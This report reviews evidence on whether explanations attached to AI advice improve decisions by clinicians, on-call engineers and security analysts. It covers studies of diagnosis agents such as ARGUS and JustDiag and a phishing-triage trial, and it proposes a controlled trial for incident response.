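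A more detailed explanation can be worse than a simple one. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed support, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. More detail made the support harder to understand and lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions described by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. Some said they would be reluctant to use the tool because the explanations took so much effort to understand.

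A few designs that encourage comparison have done better. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis and improved accuracy, but only 10 clinicians tested it. Another showed similar cases instead of highlighting parts of the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent among only 16 clinicians. Such designs deserve larger trials because they give clinicians a reason to doubt the advice, which a heat map for a single answer rarely does.

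### What the 23 positive studies compared

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. These results support explanations less strongly than they appear to, because the review accepted a baseline of either no explanation or no AI. A study that used no AI as its baseline could count as positive even if the explanation added nothing.

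In one of the review's examples of a positive effect, most of the gain came from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction added 5.2 points. The heat map added another 0.8, which was not significant, and 31 percent of the changes that clinicians made after seeing the heat maps were mistakes.

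So at most 23 studies found a benefit from the explanation itself, and probably fewer did. The review's totals don't separate studies with a prediction-only comparison from those without one. The review rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and its descriptions mention such a comparison in two of them, the neurosurgery and breast cancer studies. Neither found that explanations significantly improved decisions.

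Counting studies also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. Of the 51 studies, 33 had 10 or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 percent as having a high risk of bias.

The reviewers see more promise in explanations based on examples than in heat maps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people, in which images altered to change the model's prediction did better than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and satisfaction is a poor guide to decision quality. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice. Explanations helped in two of them, made matters worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one.

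### From diagnoses to patients

Participants who were given an image or written case could not examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment worked. They may have taken less care than they would on a ward, because a wrong diagnosis in an experiment harms nobody. They may also have had more time to study an explanation. Researchers often choose difficult cases and include a fixed number of wrong suggestions. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often an explanation would help or mislead clinicians in ordinary practice.

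The few studies in working clinics had mixed results. In one, described in a review by Ud Din and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. None of the studies in the review followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned to use explanations better or stopped reading them.

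A more accurate diagnosis also helps a patient only if it changes the treatment. Two estimates on the same side of the treatment threshold lead to the same care, even if an experiment counts one as wrong and the other as right. Ud Din and colleagues note that research on explanations in medical imaging has almost entirely neglected patient outcomes.

Effects on patient outcomes are hard to measure because they are expected to be small. Suppose heat maps raise diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, as in the Michigan experiment, and every additional correct diagnosis leads to the right treatment. In the Paris study by Ray and colleagues, the death rate among elderly patients who missed a treatment was 14 percentage points higher than among the rest. Even if the missed treatment caused the whole difference, heat maps would prevent only about two deaths per 1,000 patients (0.015 × 0.14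 = 0.0021). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect, a trial would need roughly 470,000 patients in each group.

A trial could instead measure how many patients miss a treatment they need in the emergency room, which happened to 32 percent of the patients in Paris. Detecting a fall of 1.5 percentage points would take about 15,000 patients in each group. That is still a large trial, but several hospitals could run it together. One group of physicians would see the model's scores alone, and the other would see the same scores with heat maps.

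## What is known about explanations in production computing

No experiment seems to have compared on-call engineers' decisions with and without an explanation, as experiments in medicine have done for clinicians. Researchers have mostly worked on producing better explanations. Tools such as Prodigy explain a classifier by showing which curves would have to change for its output to change. More recent tools are agents, in which a language model chooses which queries to run on a live system, reads the results and writes a diagnosis. The explanation given with the diagnosis is mainly evidence about the failing system, not an account of what the model computed.

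### How ARGUS backs up a diagnosis

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent of the same name for Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across a cluster and restarts them when they fail. When an alert arrives, ARGUS looks up runbooks (step-by-step guides for handling known problems), similar past incidents and notes on the affected part of the system. A commercial language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then queries the cluster's state, metrics, logs and message queues, choosing each query based on earlier results. It has read-only access. ARGUS then posts its report in the chat channel where the engineers are already discussing the alert.

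The model's instructions contain three rules about evidence:

- Cite a specific piece of retrieved evidence for every factual claim.
- List any signals that it could not retrieve.
- Write "Unknown" where evidence is missing, instead of inferring a value.

Before accepting a report, ARGUS also checks that the agent has collected the required kinds of evidence. If a program keeps crashing, for example, the agent must have retrieved both the program's state and its logs. If either is missing, ARGUS rejects the report and tells the agent which kind of evidence to go back for. It does not check whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. If the agent uses up its allowance of queries before it has enough evidence, the report gives that as the reason for stopping.

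A fixed rule sets the confidence label because the model's own estimates varied between runs of the same case. The rule uses the share of queries that succeeded and the number of background sources (runbooks, past incidents and notes) that contributed. If every query succeeded and at least two kinds of source contributed, the label is "Very High". If between 60 and 100 percent succeeded and at least one source contributed, it is "High".

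The query log reliably records what the agent looked at, but it doesn't show which results determined the diagnosis. An engineer can still check the cited evidence directly.

### Ten faults, ten correct diagnoses

Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test cluster and ran ARGUS once on each. Three of the faults triggered the same alert but had different causes: a nonexistent version of a program, a health check that always failed, and a command with an invalid option. ARGUS told them apart by reading the configuration and recent events. Across the ten cases, 75 of its 82 queries succeeded, and it named the correct root cause every time.

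This result is promising, but the test was small. An agent that was right only 74 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of getting all ten cases right (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). In nine of the cases, ARGUS also found a similar incident among the ten in its store, which may not happen with a new kind of failure.

In OpenRCA 2.0, a harder test of 500 cases cited by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was 76.0 percent for naming the right service but 61.5 percent when the path from cause to symptom also had to be right. About one in five correct answers therefore came without a correct account of how the failure spread.

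Two raters also scored the ARGUS reports, and an on-call engineer settled their disagreements. By this stricter standard, eight of the ten diagnoses were fully correct and two partly correct. In three reports, the evidence only partly supported the stated cause, so the rule about citing evidence did not always work. The engineer also lowered several scores on which both raters had agreed. For example, one report recommended checking the connection to a password store, although no evidence pointed to it.

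The confidence label did not identify the weaker diagnoses. By the published rule, seven reports qualify for "Very High", including both of the partly correct ones. The three that qualify only for "High" were all fully correct. Ten cases are too few to conclude that the label is misleading in general, but the rule is flawed because it counts a successful query for irrelevant data as much as one for the decisive fact.

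### What the engineers thought of the reports

Senja and colleagues then showed reports from these tests to six engineers at the company where they had developed ARGUS. All six used the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One would have trusted the report fully if it had left the fixes out.

Their caution was reasonable. Of the fixes in the ten reports, seven could be carried out as written, one was partly usable and two failed. One of the failed fixes was a command that searched Amazon's online store for a program that came from a different store. Even if fixes were as accurate as diagnoses, they would deserve more scrutiny, because a wrong fix can do damage as soon as someone carries it out, while engineers can still catch a wrong diagnosis before acting on it.

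Two of the engineers found the confidence label useful, and three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One warned that if a report shows high confidence too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the stated confidence but that nothing should raise it.

A more serious problem arose in a real incident, when ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster could not download a program but missed the cause, a clean-up policy that had deleted the program from Amazon's cloud. ARGUS had no access to that part of the cloud, and its report did not disclose this. A list of failed queries can't include a source that the agent could not query. A fixed list of the systems that ARGUS cannot access would have helped more than another confidence label.

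ARGUS records some of the gaps in its evidence, but in a section that stays closed until the engineer clicks on it. Four of the six engineers already found the reports too dense to read during an incident, and opening that section by default would give them more to read. A short line naming the most important missing evidence might be a better compromise.

These interviews recorded the engineers' opinions but did not test their decisions. The engineers estimated that ARGUS would save 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar problems and two to five minutes on routine ones, but nobody timed them. They also judged a tool built within their own company. Every test report they saw named the right cause, so the interviews could not show how they would react to a convincing report that was wrong. The same limitation applies to the intensive-care staff, who saw only correct alerts.

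### Reports that keep other causes open

A report with a single cause and a list of supporting evidence can leave out whatever points elsewhere. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, present an agent system designed to keep that information in view. It works as follows:

1. A coordinating agent proposes several possible causes and breaks each into claims that telemetry can test.
2. Specialised agents check the claims and mark each one as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.
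3. The coordinator ranks the causes by the weight of supporting assessments minus the weight of contradicting ones.
4. It then marks the incident as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled.

A stalled report still gives the leading cause, along with the remaining alternatives, the conflicts in the evidence and the next check to make. The ranking score is not a probability, so an engineer can't compare it with a threshold for acting, but the suggested check may settle the question.

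In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy system load and signs of storage trouble. A version of JustDiag without the justification procedure attributed the incident to the disks and marked the case as resolved. The full version favoured an application overloaded by connections as the explanation, kept two alternatives, and listed the evidence needed to rule out the closest one. The first report might have led an engineer to start replacing or throttling disks, while the second gave a reason to check first.

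Bi and colleagues tested both versions on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. GPT-5.4 scored the final diagnoses against accounts written by the site's engineers, and the average score rose from 51.0 to 57.7 with the justification procedure. A separate score for the quality of the reasoning record rose from 44.0 to 50.5. The second gain is less informative because that score gives credit for handling evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, the same things JustDiag adds to its reports.

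The average investigation also took longer, at 457 seconds instead of 316. JustDiag left three incidents stalled, which is too few to show whether it does so in the right cases.

In tests on a subset of ten incidents, the score for the reasoning record fell from 53.8 to 35.4 without links from findings to evidence, but the diagnosis score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. A report can therefore lose most of what makes it checkable and still look nearly as good to someone who reads only the conclusion. Without competing causes, the diagnosis score rose slightly, to 55.8. If competing causes are worth including, it is probably because they help the engineer, not because they make the agent more accurate. The tests can't show whether they help, because no engineers took part.

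### Grading the evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade studies of these systems by the setting in which researchers tested the systems. The table illustrates their grades with systems described in this report.

| Grade | Setting | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A proposal without a test | That a design is possible | A planned agent |
| E1 | Offline data or injected faults | Which system is more accurate on those cases | ARGUS's ten faults |
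| E2 | Past incidents from a live service | Accuracy on realistic cases, with hindsight | JustDiag's 66 incidents |
| E3 | A user study or deployment | That people use the system | ARGUS's six interviews |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in live use | Whether recovery improved and what harm occurred | Narya |

Of the 22 language-model systems in the survey, 14 only give advice, six choose their own queries but change nothing, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, can act. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides and leaves unsupported steps to engineers. Its test involved 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its actions, but the evidence for it comes from test environments. There is no controlled evidence from live use for either system.

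Narya, an earlier system without a language model, predicts failures in a cloud service and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured the results over 15 months, and the small number of actions made the comparison practical. A second survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), also finds stronger evidence for systems that read and diagnose than for those that make changes.

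The grades rank studies by setting, not quality. Interviews with six people rank above a test on 66 real incidents, although the interviews provide less evidence about accuracy. Even an E4 result might not be evidence about explanations. If a company recovered from incidents faster after introducing an agent, the reason could be the diagnosis, the time saved on searching or the evidence in the report.

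### Studies of opinion

Researchers have studied explanations more in security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible attacks, than in on-call work. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 248 people and interviews with 24. When analysts first looked at an alert, they wanted to know which indicators had triggered it and what to do next. They paid little attention to charts of feature weights. They also wanted to see how several alerts might form one attack, which an explanation of a single output can't show.

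Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. This might count in favour of explanations, but people could also accept a wrong alert because it is well documented.

In a simulation from the same paper, analysts sorted ten alerts. They took an average of 3.3 minutes per alert with explanations adapted to their role, compared with 4.1 minutes with basic explanations. Rastogi and colleagues don't report how many analysts took part or how often they were right, so the faster decisions could have been better or worse.

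*Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies* tested a tool that analyzes logs and explains its results. Six practitioners with more than ten years' experience each rated 200 outputs, and the average for usefulness and readability was 4.42 out of 5. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers had removed every incorrect output beforehand. In the tool's accuracy tests on two datasets, only 25 and 29 percent of its alarms were right. Most of the alarms an engineer would see are therefore false, and the ratings don't cover the explanations for them.

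### Experiments that measured decisions

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured decisions made with four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. They were right 65 percent of the time with a display of the model's confidence, 71 percent with a short written rationale, 78 percent with a counterfactual explanation, and 82 percent with a confidence bar that opened to show a rationale.

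The confidence display is close to advice without an explanation, although users could also hover over it to see how hypothetical changes would affect the confidence. If it is treated as unexplained advice, adding reasons raised accuracy by 17 points, far more than in the experiments with beer and book reviews, where a plain confidence score did just as well as explanations. But each style accounts for only 96 decisions, half of them by students. Rajhans also doesn't report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, so some of the gain could have come from people agreeing more often with advice that was mostly correct. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales without question.

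A larger trial at Microsoft included deliberately wrong advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each judge whether 25 emails reported by employees were malicious. One group saw an agent's verdicts and could open a brief rationale for each, while a control group worked without the agent. Two of the verdicts were wrong, one marking a malicious email as harmless and the other marking a harmless email as malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created the two errors by reversing its verdicts and attaching plausible rationales.

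| Agent's verdict | Analysts right with the agent | Analysts right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 54% | 83% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not significant, and analysts seem to have investigated those emails whatever the agent concluded. A "not malicious" verdict had much more influence. When it was wrong, analysts missed 46 percent of the malicious emails, compared with 17 percent without the agent.

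Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The analysts learned that about 95 percent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. For every 100 such verdicts, the agent's help would prevent about 20 false alarms (95 × 0.21) and cause about 1.5 extra misses (5 × 0.29). It would do more harm than good if missing a malicious email were more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

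Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails that the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That would save a lot of time, but analysts who looked at wrongly cleared emails caught 54 percent of them, and under Bono's proposal they would catch none.

The trial measured the combined effect of the verdict and the rationale. No group saw the verdict alone, so the rationale could have made the wrong advice more or less persuasive, or it could have had no effect.

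Field studies don't separate the two either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), eight on-call engineers worked with an agent for eight weeks, after a period without one. The agent was active on every incident in the second period, so the study compares having an agent with not having one. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), security analysts used an AI companion on alerts they chose themselves. Its reasoning influenced their judgements, so their decisions aren't an independent check on its accuracy.

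### A trial for on-call engineers

A useful trial would give engineers the same incidents and the same advice, and vary only the evidence. In one condition, engineers would see a diagnosis, a proposed fix and a confidence label. In the other, they would also see the supporting log lines and charts, the sources the agent could not reach and the strongest alternative cause. Each engineer would work under both conditions but see each incident only once, with incidents randomly assigned to conditions.

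Some of the advice has to be wrong. Suppose a new release leaks memory, but the report attributes the problem to a busy neighbouring program and recommends moving that program. The evidence might include a real chart of the program's high memory use, but also show that the trouble began ten minutes after the release, which would give the engineer a reason to reject the diagnosis. Researchers should take such cases from an agent's actual mistakes where they can, because an invented rationale may be easier or harder to recognise as wrong than a real one.

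Researchers also need to choose the proportion of wrong advice carefully. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical experiment on time-critical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The aim was to include enough mistakes to measure overreliance without making people distrust the system.

The two outcomes that matter most are recovery time and harmful actions. Recovery time should run from the alert until the service meets its target and stays there, so a restart that hides a leak for a few minutes doesn't count. Harmful actions would include rebooting a healthy machine, rolling back a release that had nothing to do with the fault, and erasing the contents of memory that engineers need to find the cause. Experts should agree on the list of harmful actions before the trial starts. Researchers should report results separately for right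 and wrong advice.

Such a trial is feasible. Suppose engineers who receive wrong advice take a harmful action 46 percent of the time without evidence, the miss rate in Bono's trial, and 30 percent of the time with evidence. If their decisions are independent, the trial would need about 144 cases of wrong advice in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. With each engineer handling 12 incidents, three of them with wrong advice, it would need about 96 engineers in total. That is many more than took part in the on-call studies, but fewer than the 167 analysts Bono recruited.

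A third condition could show engineers evidence without a recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) does this for network intrusions, giving analysts evidence for and against each type of attack and leaving the classification to them. If engineers did as well with the evidence alone, a company could leave out the diagnosis and avoid the risk that a wrong one misleads them.

The first trial should use injected faults on a test system, where a harmful action hurts no customers. Injected faults tend to be cleaner than real ones, so a second trial could randomly show or hide the evidence in an agent's ordinary reports on a live service. Researchers could not deliberately add wrong advice in this second trial, so it would have to run long enough for the agent to make its own mistakes.
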